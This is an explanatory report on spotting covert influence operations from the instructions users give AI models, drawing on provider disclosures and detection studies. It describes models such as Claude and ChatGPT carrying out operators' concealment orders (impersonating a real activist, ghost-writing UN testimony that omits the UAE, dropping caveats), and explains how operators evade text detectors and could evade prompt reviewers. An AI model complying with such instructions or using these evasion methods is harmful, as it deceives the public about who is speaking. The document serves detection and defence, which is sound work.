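# Detecting covert influence operations from the instructions users give AI models

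## Influence operations and what an AI provider can see of them

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion or political outcomes that deceives people about who is behind it. Governments, domestic political operators, exile movements and private firms that sell influence to clients all run such operations. Operators now draft posts, articles and plans with AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text in reply to a user's instructions. An operator who wants a comment to sound like a local fisherman has to tell the model so. The company that runs the model, the AI provider, receives that request, often before anyone else outside the operation has seen the resulting material.

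### What makes an operation covert

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of misuse they have stopped, and both define influence operations by what the operators hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes efforts to manipulate public discourse with the intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Neither definition requires the message to be false or specifies a political side.

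The definitions are not equally strict. Anthropic's says only that concealment is "typically" involved, so read literally it also covers a state broadcaster that distorts the news under its own name. OpenAI's includes hiding "intentions", which could cover the many lawful lobbyists who keep their motives to themselves. The common core is covert intent, meaning the aim of influencing people while deceiving them about the speaker, the coordination behind a message, or the sponsor (whoever commissions or pays for it).

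Withholding a name is not enough to make a post deceptive. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, defended online anonymity and pseudonymity because they protect vulnerable speakers, and added that a ban would do little to stop well-funded actors. Readers who see an obvious pseudonym know that they haven't been told who the writer is. But if a foreign ministry pays for posts under the name of an invented fisherman, readers are misled about who is speaking and have no reason to question it.

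Whether a message hides its source is separate from whether it is false, whether it persuades, and whether several people coordinated it, though these are easily confused. Someone who shares a wrong claim about a vaccine under their own name spreads a falsehood without hiding who they are. Covert accounts can also share real news. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used invented American personas on X to blame data centres for rising electricity bills and link to legitimate news stories on the subject.

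Trying to persuade is also a poor sign of a covert operation. A party's election advert tries to persuade people openly, under the party's name, while a covert operation may not need to change any minds. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University. Their team followed 11 made-up stories that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had planted about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X. Linvill thinks the Russians wanted to change what people talk about, which can be as useful to them as changing what people think.

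A trade union that asks its members to post the same slogan on the same morning is coordinating them, but it deceives nobody if the members are real. Investigators use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" only for accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them or whether they are independent. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said, in a notice quoted by François, that it had acted "based on their behavior, not the content they posted".

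Even honest work can come from a hidden source. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reported on a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through a fabricated identity. Much of what it published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

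### What a user gives a model

A user's instructions consist of prompts, standing instructions, uploaded files and memory files. A prompt is a message the user sends to the model, and it may include constraints such as a maximum length, a tone or a list of forbidden words. The user writes standing instructions once, and the software applies them to every later conversation. Users can also upload files for the model to summarise, translate or imitate. Memory files carry notes from one session to the next, so the user need not explain the job again. The output is what the model produces in reply, such as a post, an article, an image or a piece of code.

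A concealment instruction tells the model to leave out, disguise or invent something so that the audience misjudges who is speaking or why. In OpenAI's August case, for example, the operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

Such an instruction may not be in the prompt. Anthropic found operators who reused doctrine files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and it observed that operations increasingly keep their directions in persistent memory files. In such a campaign, a reviewer who reads only the day's prompt might see a bland request for the next batch of comments and miss the order to pose as local residents, which the user wrote in a file weeks earlier.

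### One campaign from three vantage points

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, proposed analysing operations phase by phase so that investigators could catch them sooner and compare findings. The following invented example needs only five phases. Suppose the energy ministry of a gas-exporting country wants a coastal town abroad to reject an undersea power cable, because the cable would let the region buy less gas.

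**Commission.** The ministry hires a marketing agency in a private meeting, which the AI provider, the social media platform and the outside researcher cannot see. The provider may find evidence of it later if someone at the agency uploads the client's brief for translation, and a researcher may find some in a leak or a company register. Otherwise the sponsor can stay hidden even after the rest of the campaign has been exposed. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles.

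**Planning.** The agency asks a model what people in the town already complain about. It also asks for a posting timetable and for twelve residents with names, jobs and habits of speech. These are personas, invented or borrowed identities under which the agency will publish. Only the provider can see this work. Anthropic notes that social media sites usually encounter an operation once its content is circulating, whereas Anthropic may see it while the operators are still building it. At this stage, the platform can see at most twelve new accounts that have done nothing wrong. A researcher might later notice the date on which the agency registered a website.

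The provider's head start depends on operators using its model for planning, and often they don't. Anthropic concluded that the actor behind a Russian operation in the Central African Republic had done most of its planning offline before sending Claude anything, based on the operation's reused templates and standing instructions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but status reports the user later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

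**Writing.** The agency asks the model for forty comments of under 200 characters in the voices of the twelve residents. It tells the model not to mention gas or the ministry and to avoid any phrase that might sound translated. One of the comments reads: "Thirty years I've fished this bay and nobody asked us about the cable." The provider can see both the prompt and the comments, while the platform and the researcher will see the comments only later, without the prompt. But the provider cannot tell from the prompt or the comments alone where the comments will go. A novelist or a teacher preparing a class on propaganda might have made much the same request.

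Once the accounts start posting, the platform can see where they sign in from, what devices they use and how closely their timing matches, but only on its own service. François observed in 2019 that companies mostly responded within their own platforms while campaigns ran across several. Researchers can read the public posts and profiles but have to infer the rest.

Anthropic writes that its visibility ends when an operation goes live, and that it then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. Its investigators look for published text that matches what the model produced. Even when this works well, it may uncover only part of an operation. In the August case, OpenAI found its model's comments on five services, where many of them promoted the website of a supposed think tank. But ChatGPT had generated none of the website's articles. Many were copied from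 real academic writing, which the site sometimes credited to the wrong people.

**Audience reaction.** The townspeople reply, share or scroll past, and the platform can count all three. Researchers get public totals and whatever searches the platform permits, which can be enough for good work. The Clemson team relied mainly on counts, comparing the number of posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy with the number that also mentioned, for instance, a yacht, before and after the yacht story appeared. The provider learns about the reaction only if the agency returns for help with a progress report, and the agency has an incentive to exaggerate its results to its client. Anthropic found dashboards built for a campaign in Malaysia that recorded figures in the millions for one official's account, but it could not verify them.

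None of the three can see what the town now thinks of the cable. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, acknowledges that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

### Measuring spread

Since changed minds are so hard to observe, investigators usually grade how far an operation has travelled. The common yardstick is the one that Ben Nimmo set out in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which has six categories:

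1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

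OpenAI put one of its two June cases in Category One and the August case at the lower end of Category Three. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), an operation that OpenAI exposed in October was the first Category Five operation it had disrupted. A low category from an AI provider may mean that the public ignored the campaign, or that the provider banned the accounts before the campaign reached an audience.

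*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits with those that do not. If the agency's fisherman spent a year winning the trust of thirty people in one local group and turned them all against the cable, the operation would still be in Category One unless it led to a policy response or other concrete action. The scale also cannot separate the agency's campaign from a sincere one by real fishermen, which may also reach the national papers, because none of the six categories depends on whether the speakers are who they claim to be.

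### Actor, behaviour, content

Investigators judging whether a campaign is covert commonly sort their evidence under three headings that François proposed. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the deception. Behaviour is the set of techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Content is the posts themselves. François pointed out that content is the most visible of the three, because every user can form an opinion of a post but hardly anyone can trace it to an actor or see a pattern across accounts. The platforms know far more about actors and behaviour than anyone outside them.

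OpenAI's February report gives a practical reason to look beyond the content of posts. Some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, most likely because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity.

François wrote before operators could give instructions to chatbots, and an AI provider does not fit neatly into the scheme. It sees the content before publication. It gets hints about the actor, such as prompts in Russian that ask for comments in English and are sent through a VPN, a service that masks where a user is connecting from. Its evidence of behaviour is a statement of plans, written by the person who means to carry them out. The agency's request for twelve fictitious residents is evidence of this kind, and no platform or researcher would normally get to read it. The provider must learn from other sources whether the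 twelve ever posted.

The question is whether instructions reveal covert intent more reliably than the text a model produces. "More reliably" here means missing fewer operations at the same rate of false accusations, since any reviewer can miss fewer operations by accusing more people. Suppose two reviewers examine the same accounts, one reading only outputs and the other only instructions, and each wrongly accuses one legitimate user in a thousand. If the first finds 20 of the 50 operations present and the second finds 35, instructions are the better evidence. But if the second finds 35 only by accusing ten times as many innocent users, the comparison doesn't show which evidence is better.

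The comparison also depends on which operations are counted. OpenAI's February report describes Chinese operators who used AI models installed on their own systems. Platforms and researchers can still examine the text these models produce once it is posted publicly, but the instructions never reach a provider. If those operations count, a reviewer who relies on instructions will miss them all.

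## What the finished text can and cannot show

In a campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. They posted short comments in English on X, some with a cartoon or a generic picture of the electricity market that they had captioned. Many of the comments were about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The operators argued that data centres and AI applications increase demand, which raises auction prices and leaves ordinary households paying more. The posts also included links to real news and hashtags such as #capacityauction.

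OpenAI could see the prompts that the operators used to produce the comments. The operators wrote in Simplified Chinese, and they connected through VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They also uploaded a report on how to influence public opinion and set up social media accounts that would evade the platforms' detection systems. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

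A reader could not have learned any of that from the posts. Any householder with a higher bill who read the local paper could have written them. OpenAI acknowledges that the operation drew on worries Americans already had, and that foreign operators have long latched onto "sincerely held beliefs". Software trained to detect these posts by their content would mostly learn to detect people who object to data centres. Those people may come under suspicion even without such software. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate.

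### Reading intent from a single article

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to infer an author's aims from the text. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) presents MALINT, a collection of 1,600 English news articles. Trained annotators judged 584 of the articles to be disinformation, then marked which of five aims the author of each had, such as changing political views, promoting anti-scientific views or undermining trust in public institutions. Two annotators working separately agreed about the aims 65% of the time, compared with 85% on whether an article was disinformation. They settled most of their differences by discussion.

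The researchers then tested 12 language models on 500 of the articles, checking for one intent at a time. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases and is usually right when it flags one. The best model scored 0.74 on anti-scientific intent but only 0.50 on the intent to change political views, where random guessing scored 0.16. When the models had to assign all five labels together, the best one scored 0.82 on an average that gives common labels more weight. The models included GPT 4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3, which are well behind today's models, so a new test would probably produce higher scores.

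Even a better model would be scored against aims that the annotators inferred from the articles, so a perfect score would mean that it reads articles as they do, not that it knows what each author wanted. The annotators also looked for malicious intent only in disinformation, on the view that credible content has none. Under that rule, a Data Center Bandwagon comment that made a fair point about prices and linked to a real story would count as innocent. None of the five aims concerns hiding who is speaking, and an open partisan can hold several of them.

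### Patterns across many texts

Comparing forty comments can reveal what one comment does not, such as twelve supposed residents of the coastal town making the same point about the cable in slightly different words. Anyone can collect public posts without a provider's help, and a provider that matches its model's output to a live post knows that the user did more than experiment. If the operator privately runs a downloaded open-weight model, the posts may be the only evidence investigators get.

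Detectors are hard to test because nobody knows for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by creating campaigns themselves and inserting them into real data. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025, then added groups of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model gave each fake channel the voice of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover. Each fake channel also published four posts a day, or one in the quietest campaigns, that promoted an invented story, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid convoys.

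The researchers made 20 such campaigns, each in three versions, and ran five detectors on them. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Where it works (AUC) | Where it struggles (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| The same text within an hour | Every channel posts the same text (perfect) | Each channel posts its own rewording (0.36–0.53) |
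| The same link within an hour | Posts carry a shared link (perfect) | Posts carry no link (no useful signal) |
| Posts in the same two-minute slots | Channels post within five minutes of each other (0.95–0.97) | Channels spread their posts over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar wording within six hours | Reworded stories with distinctive names (0.86–0.93) | Vague stories (0.74–0.80), or only five channels (0.63) |
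| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day (1.00) | One vague campaign post a day (0.87–0.94) |

An operator with a language model can easily evade the detectors in the first three rows by asking for fresh wording, staggering the posts and leaving out the link. The detector that compares meanings is much harder to evade. It turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers even in different languages. It detected every campaign that published four posts a day per channel, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

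It did badly on the quiet campaigns, although its AUC looks respectable. Of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious, an average of one or fewer belonged to the campaign. The rest were the ordinary channels that most resembled each other.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also calculated what share of ordinary channels the detector would wrongly flag if it had to catch 80% of a campaign's channels. For the louder campaigns, the share was at most 0.3%. For a quiet campaign in which each channel told the story in a different borrowed voice, it was 16.6%, or roughly 30 ordinary channels flagged for every eight fake ones caught. The error rate also varied between groups. The detector flagged 29% of the channels that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small (there were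 only eight Israeli channels), so the exact figures are uncertain. But the errors have a clear cause, since channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same government will publish similar things without any secret arrangement.

In a second experiment, the researchers put the campaigns into a simulated Telegram where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The same detector did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6, mainly because the simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do. A smaller reason was that the fake channels published more cover material than before, which diluted the campaign. Real platforms may become more like the simulation as more people write their posts with AI. Some of the simulated ordinary channels also retold the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged several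 of them as members. It could make the same mistake with a real fisherman whom the agency's comments had persuaded.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, proposes excessive consistency within an account as a warning sign, after finding it in four language models small enough to run on ordinary computers. Each model played eight political personas, from far left to far right, in replies to threads from a Reddit debating forum. Across 180 threads, the models produced 11,520 replies and refused no requests. Another model scored how well each reply fitted its persona's style, tone and political stance on a scale from 1 to 5. Typical scores were between 4.1 and 4.3, and they hardly changed when the scoring model could also see the conversation.

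The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it as a detection method. The experiment had no human replies for comparison, so it cannot show that the personas were more consistent than real people. Committed socialists and libertarians, for example, can also be very consistent when they argue online. The judge was also a version of one of the four models that wrote the replies.

### Text against posting behaviour

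Several researchers have asked whether the public record of what users did on a platform is a better guide to influence operations than what they wrote. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had linked 99 of them to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts by hand. The researchers recorded each user's history as a sequence of moves, such as opening a thread, commenting on a post, replying to someone or waiting for a reply. From this sequence they estimated how likely the user was to make each move in each situation, and gave those probabilities to a classifier. A second classifier was given only numerical summaries of what the users had written.

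The classifier that used activity had an F1 score of 94.9%, averaged over trolls and ordinary users, compared with 91.2% for the one that used text. With only three actions per user, the scores were 91.4% and 74.2%. The trolls often began by opening several threads in quick succession, while new users more commonly began by replying to others. The activity classifier lost its advantage when the researchers simulated stolen accounts, in which an ordinary user had produced the first half of the history. It scored 86.1% on these accounts, and the text classifier scored 86.6%.

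These percentages come from tests on about 99 trolls and 99 ordinary users at a time, which is much easier than searching a whole platform. After ten actions, the best activity method wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary users, and the text method 17%. If the lower rate held for all 11,965 ordinary users in the data, the activity method would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them while finding 88 trolls.

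Text did far worse in another study of the same Russian operation. *ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) compared the trolls with Reddit users who had replied to them or reposted their headlines. A classifier that read only text had an AUC of 50.7%, about chance. A classifier that used who interacted with whom reached 92.2%, and adding text raised this only to 93.7%.

The choice of ordinary users may explain much of the disagreement. Schneider and colleagues drew theirs from 15 forums about news, politics, human rights and sexual identity, while the trolls were also active in forums about cryptocurrency and funny pictures. A text classifier could have done well partly by picking up on the topic. Saeed and colleagues picked users who were in the same conversations as the trolls, so the topic would have helped less. Their study also used a different language model and had far more ordinary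 users per troll, and these differences may also have affected the results. Still, anyone investigating Data Center Bandwagon would face the harder task of ruling out innocent people who make the same argument.

Both studies compare text with behaviour on a platform, and neither covers prompts. The Russian trolls of 2015 to 2018 wrote their posts themselves, so there were no prompts for an AI provider to receive.

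### Instructions that leak into the text

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that planted the yacht story, with 2,385 articles by human journalists on similar subjects. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more opinionated and more negative, and they became more negative towards the end. About 11% of their sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the ordinary press. Occasionally, an operator also accidentally publishes the instructions given to the AI model.

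On 50 of the 84 sites, the researchers also found traces of the model's work that the operators had failed to delete. In 115 articles, the model had added remarks about its task, such as a note that the original story did not mention France's president, Emmanuel Macron. In one article, it had left a checklist reporting on each of ten instructions, which included rewriting the source article in French, removing all mention of other media, condemning Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and speaking well of Vladimir Putin.

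This is the closest thing to a real case in which both the instructions and the finished text are visible. An analyst can tell from the articles alone that they quote few people, but so do many honest opinion columns. The checklist shows that someone ordered the model to strip the sources out. But a fiercely partisan editor might have given most of the same orders, and the list contains neither a sponsor's name nor an instruction to pose as a newspaper. The clearest sign of deception was on the websites, some of which imitated real French news outlets.

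The checklist comes from a single article, but remarks in the other 114 led Icard and colleagues to conclude that the operators applied a fixed set of editorial rules throughout. Their analysis of the writing suggested that the operators used Llama 3 models and perhaps models from the French company Mistral. Operators can run many of these models themselves, so the instructions may never have reached a provider, and outsiders may have been able to see them only through the leak.

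Instructions may also leave subtler traces. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes experiments in which classifiers are used to identify the hidden standing instruction behind a model's answers. One instruction told the model that it loved owls and should show that love in its answers, and another told it that it loved trains. As the title indicates, base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, could detect intentions that an assistant asked directly would miss.

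An investigator would have a harder job, because the classifiers chose from a given list of two or six instructions, and nobody has such a list for a suspicious account on X. Concealment is also harder to spot than a love of owls, because it often consists of leaving something out. The agency told its model not to mention gas, and a comment about the cable that doesn't mention gas looks like most others.

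### How to compare prompts with outputs directly

No published study appears to have scored prompts and outputs separately on the same influence-operation cases, and existing tests mostly examine one or the other. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) has models write posts supporting claims from real information operations and checks whether the output repeats, strengthens or weakens the claim. Its prompts never mention disinformation or the claim's source, so a reviewer would find few signs of concealment in them. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), models read a user's prompt, describe the intent behind it and label it harmful or safe, without considering any output.

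*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training, uses both the user's request and the model's reply. One automated grader rates the user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious before it can see the final reply, and other graders assess how helpful and how harmful the reply is. Because the paper aims to train models to answer more safely, it does not compare the request and the reply as evidence about the user. A study that did compare them could also have intent rated before the grader sees the reply.

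Such a test should use whole accounts, with perhaps a month of activity each, because a reviewer can often learn little from a single prompt or comment. It would need at least 50 accounts from operations confirmed by something other than prompts, such as a leaked contract or a platform's own investigation. If a provider found the accounts by reading prompts, the sample would miss operations with bland prompts, which would make prompts look like better evidence than they are. Only providers have both the prompts and the finished text for real accounts, but researchers could add simulated accounts by paying people to act as the agency, with a written brief from the ministry.

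The choice of legitimate accounts matters just as much, because any method would look good if they were random users asking for recipes. The sample should include many people whose work resembles an influence operation, such as campaign staff, advertising copywriters, novelists and researchers who study propaganda. It should also include sincere opponents of data centres who use a model to polish their posts.

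Reviewers would then judge the accounts in separate groups. One group would see only the instructions, one only the outputs, one both, and one the public posts and posting history available to an outside researcher. Nobody should judge the same account twice, and every group should have the same amount of time. The output group must see all of an account's texts together, since *TeleTwin* suggests that text evidence is strongest when there are many texts to compare. The instructions and outputs would overlap, because users paste drafts into prompts and models repeat instructions in their replies. The organisers could therefore score everything once as it stands and again with the duplicated passages removed.

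A reviewer might flag the Data Center Bandwagon prompts only because they were in Chinese, so a second set of reviewers should see every prompt in English translation. If instructions lose their advantage in translation, the first reviewers were reacting more to the user's language than to any sign of concealment. They would probably also have flagged a Chinese-speaking resident of Virginia who wanted help with a letter about an electricity bill.

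The organisers would compare the groups at the same rate of false accusations, which takes a large sample of legitimate accounts. A group that accused none of 3,000 such accounts could claim only, with 95% confidence, that its true rate of false accusations was below about one in a thousand. The number of operations matters too. If one group caught 35 of 50 operations and another caught 20, the difference would be convincing, but a result of 30 to 25 could easily be luck.

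In a last round, the organisers should tell the simulated operators that someone is reading their prompts. The operators might then claim to be writing a novel, or ask for one harmless-looking comment at a time. In *TeleTwin*, an operator could evade the simpler text detectors without any drawback, and evading a reader of prompts might be just as easy. But if an agency never tells the model to sound like a fisherman, its staff have to make the comments sound that way themselves. The organisers could measure how much this hinders the operators by timing them and asking local people which comments they believe.

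## Reading instructions for signs of concealment

The marketing agency asked for forty comments about the undersea cable. The rest of its request consists of constraints, from a 200-character limit to a ban on mentioning gas or the ministry. A reviewer will learn more from these constraints than from the task, because many people want comments about a cable but few of them need the model to avoid mentioning gas or a ministry.

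A reviewer can read a single request in five steps:

1. Separate the task from its constraints, and list the constraints one by one.
2. Ask what each constraint keeps from the audience.
3. Ask whether the audience would judge the message differently if it knew.
4. List the innocent reasons someone might have for writing the same thing.
5. Note what further fact would decide between those reasons and a covert one.

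Step two removes the 200-character limit, because it hides nothing. Step three removes constraints that hide something readers wouldn't care about. A minister's speech rarely names the speechwriter, and few listeners would change their minds about the policy if they learned the name. But the townspeople would read the fisherman's comment very differently if they knew that a gas exporter had paid for it. Careful reviewers will probably disagree most often at this step, because they have to guess what strangers care about. It may help to consider whether the instruction would embarrass anyone if it were printed under the published comment. An instruction to keep the comment under 200 characters, for example, would not.

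Step four makes a reviewer who already suspects the user look for other explanations. A novelist might forbid any mention of gas because the characters don't know about the ministry's scheme, and a teacher might forbid it so that pupils work out the motive themselves.

Telling these explanations apart usually requires evidence from outside the prompt. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), from the NATO StratCom COE research centre in Riga, divides the evidence for attribution into technical, behavioural and contextual. In the cable case, technical evidence could be a login that ties the twelve residents' accounts to the agency. Behavioural evidence could be that the twelve always back each other up, and the ministry's interest in selling gas would be contextual evidence. The novelist's comments would appear in a manuscript instead.

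Published cases contain seven kinds of concealment instruction. Operators tell a model to hide the writer's nationality, invent a speaker, make coordinated posts look spontaneous, leave out the sponsor, remove a source's state affiliation, drop caveats about unverified claims, or keep a favoured leader out of criticism. The DISARM Foundation maintains a framework that gives investigators a common vocabulary for some of these. Its entry on concealing sponsorship, *Technique T0130.001*, covers both front organisations and accounts that give a false location. When reading prompts, it is better to treat hiding a sponsor and faking a location separately, because far more people have an innocent reason to sound local than to hide who is paying them.

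### Hiding or inventing the speaker

Hiding the writer's nationality is the weakest evidence of the seven signs. The Russian operators who promoted a supposed think tank asked for this, but so do people who write in a second language and want an email to sound native. Even a request like "nobody should be able to tell I'm Russian" may come from an émigré who is tired of hostile replies. The deciding fact is whether the writer pretends to be someone else, as an operator does when posing as a local resident. The émigré is still giving a personal opinion, only in better English.

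Requests to remove the signs of AI writing are common and are weak evidence of an influence operation. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who made such requests so that a radio station's news would not look AI-generated, but job applicants make them for their cover letters too.

An invented speaker is better evidence of concealment if the audience will take the speaker for a real person. The operators of Data Center Bandwagon posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. According to OpenAI, they asked for messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer, now living in the US, to talk about the failures of American policy. They may have hoped to deceive only one or two people, but those people would surely have wanted to know that the admiring messages came from a social media team in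 China. In Iran, a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult") repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no apparent link to those services.

A request for an invented speaker, such as "a fisherman in his fifties who distrusts the council", is at most moderate evidence of concealment, because novelists, game designers and call-centre trainers also invent speakers. The evidence is much stronger if the user also asks for things that only a live account needs, such as a username, a profile biography or a reply to a real person's post.

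Some operators impersonate a real person. Anthropic describes a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, that copied an activist's Telegram account. An operator had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. An innocent user might send almost the same request, because people upload their own old posts and ask a model to write in their style. The reviewer needs to know whether the user wrote the posts or has the author's permission to imitate them. If neither is true and the model is talking to the author's contacts, it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for the request.

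Asking a model to make coordinated posts look spontaneous is strong evidence of concealment, as when a user in Kenya wanted batches of political tweets to pass for grassroots opinion. A reviewer should give such a request far more weight than a request for variety. A charity drafting sample posts for its volunteers may ask for ten versions only to avoid repetition, whereas a user who writes "Make it look as though nobody organised this" wants to influence what readers believe about where the posts came from. If somebody did organise them, that user is asking for help with a deception. The request still doesn't show that the purpose is political, since some advertisers also want their promotions to look spontaneous.

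### Leaving out the sponsor

Hiding the sponsor is central to most covert operations, but a reviewer can easily misread an instruction to do so. It may be innocent, since public relations agencies rarely put their own names in clients' press releases and some donors ask charities not to thank them in public. A reviewer may also not realize that a forbidden name is the sponsor's. Early Instagram posts in the Mojahedin network avoided naming the group so that its propaganda would look like neutral news. A reviewer who saw only the instruction not to name the Mojahedin might have guessed that the user disliked them or wanted to avoid an argument about them.

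The most elaborate known example is an operation that Anthropic calls GTG-84002 and links with high confidence to government officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A single operator ran it through a Claude persona named "Deadshot", whose standing instructions set the goal of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, a Sunni Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. They also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports written on behalf of the state.

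As part of the work, the operator had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, and used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make the two speakers look like independent local witnesses. The instructions ensured that neither speech mentioned the UAE.

The omission matters because of the war in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the paramilitaries, which the UAE denies. About a week before Anthropic published its findings, a UN fact-finding mission reported that companies and recruiters operating from several countries, including the UAE, had helped supply the group with weapons and personnel.

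This request asks for speeches, with the constraint that they not mention the UAE. That omission would have kept the Council from hearing about the UAE's alleged part in the war and from suspecting its involvement in the testimony. Diplomats would surely discount a witness's account of a war if they knew that a government accused of fuelling it had supplied the words.

A genuine Sudanese witness might have asked for the same omission, perhaps because they had relatives working in Dubai or wanted to spend a short speaking slot on the crimes of Sudanese Islamists. Having someone else draft the speech isn't suspicious either, since many witnesses need help with a formal statement. If a reviewer had seen only the request for the speeches, the missing country would have been weak evidence.

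Other material from the account was much stronger evidence of an influence operation. The standing instructions named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator paid for the network of 300 fake influencers, which a frightened witness would have no reason to do. An internal report called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". The operator also compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

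Anthropic contradicts itself about whether the testimony was delivered. In its overview of trends, it lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience. The operator's intent is equally clear in both versions, but if nobody gave the speeches, the operation never deceived the Council.

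### Hiding where a claim comes from

Readers also judge a claim by its source. Anthropic found operators who told Claude to remove the signs that an article came from a state outlet. The people behind Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site, took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and passed them off as independent Malaysian reporting.

If a user plans to publish an article as news, an instruction to remove every trace of the state outlet it came from is fairly strong evidence of concealment, because knowing the source would clearly help readers judge the article. It is also one of the easier signs to check, since anyone who finds the published article can see whether it credits the source. But users can have honest reasons to remove an outlet's name. An editor might cut "Xinhua reports" from every paragraph because the credit is already at the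 top of the page, and a psychologist might remove it to test whether readers trust an article less when they know its origin.

An instruction to drop caveats can hide how little the writer knows. In a case that Anthropic ties to a Russian state media operation, the user told Claude to remove its notes that some claims were unverified and to present everything as confirmed. Many honest users also find that models hedge too much, and a reporter who has since spoken to two witnesses is right to delete the warning. The difference is whether the user had evidence that the model lacked. A user who had none was willing to mislead people, but that is only a weak sign of a covert operation, since politicians also spread rumours as fact under their own names.

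Anthropic does not say which operation this was. It may have been one of the four accounts grouped as GTG-24015, whose users made Claude part of the news desks of Russian state media, or the radio operation in the Central African Republic, which also worked with Russian state outlets.

One GTG-24015 user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition social media posts into articles in Russian. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published the articles, and a network of other outlets then repeated them. A reader who saw the same story in several places could easily think that several newsrooms had confirmed it. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

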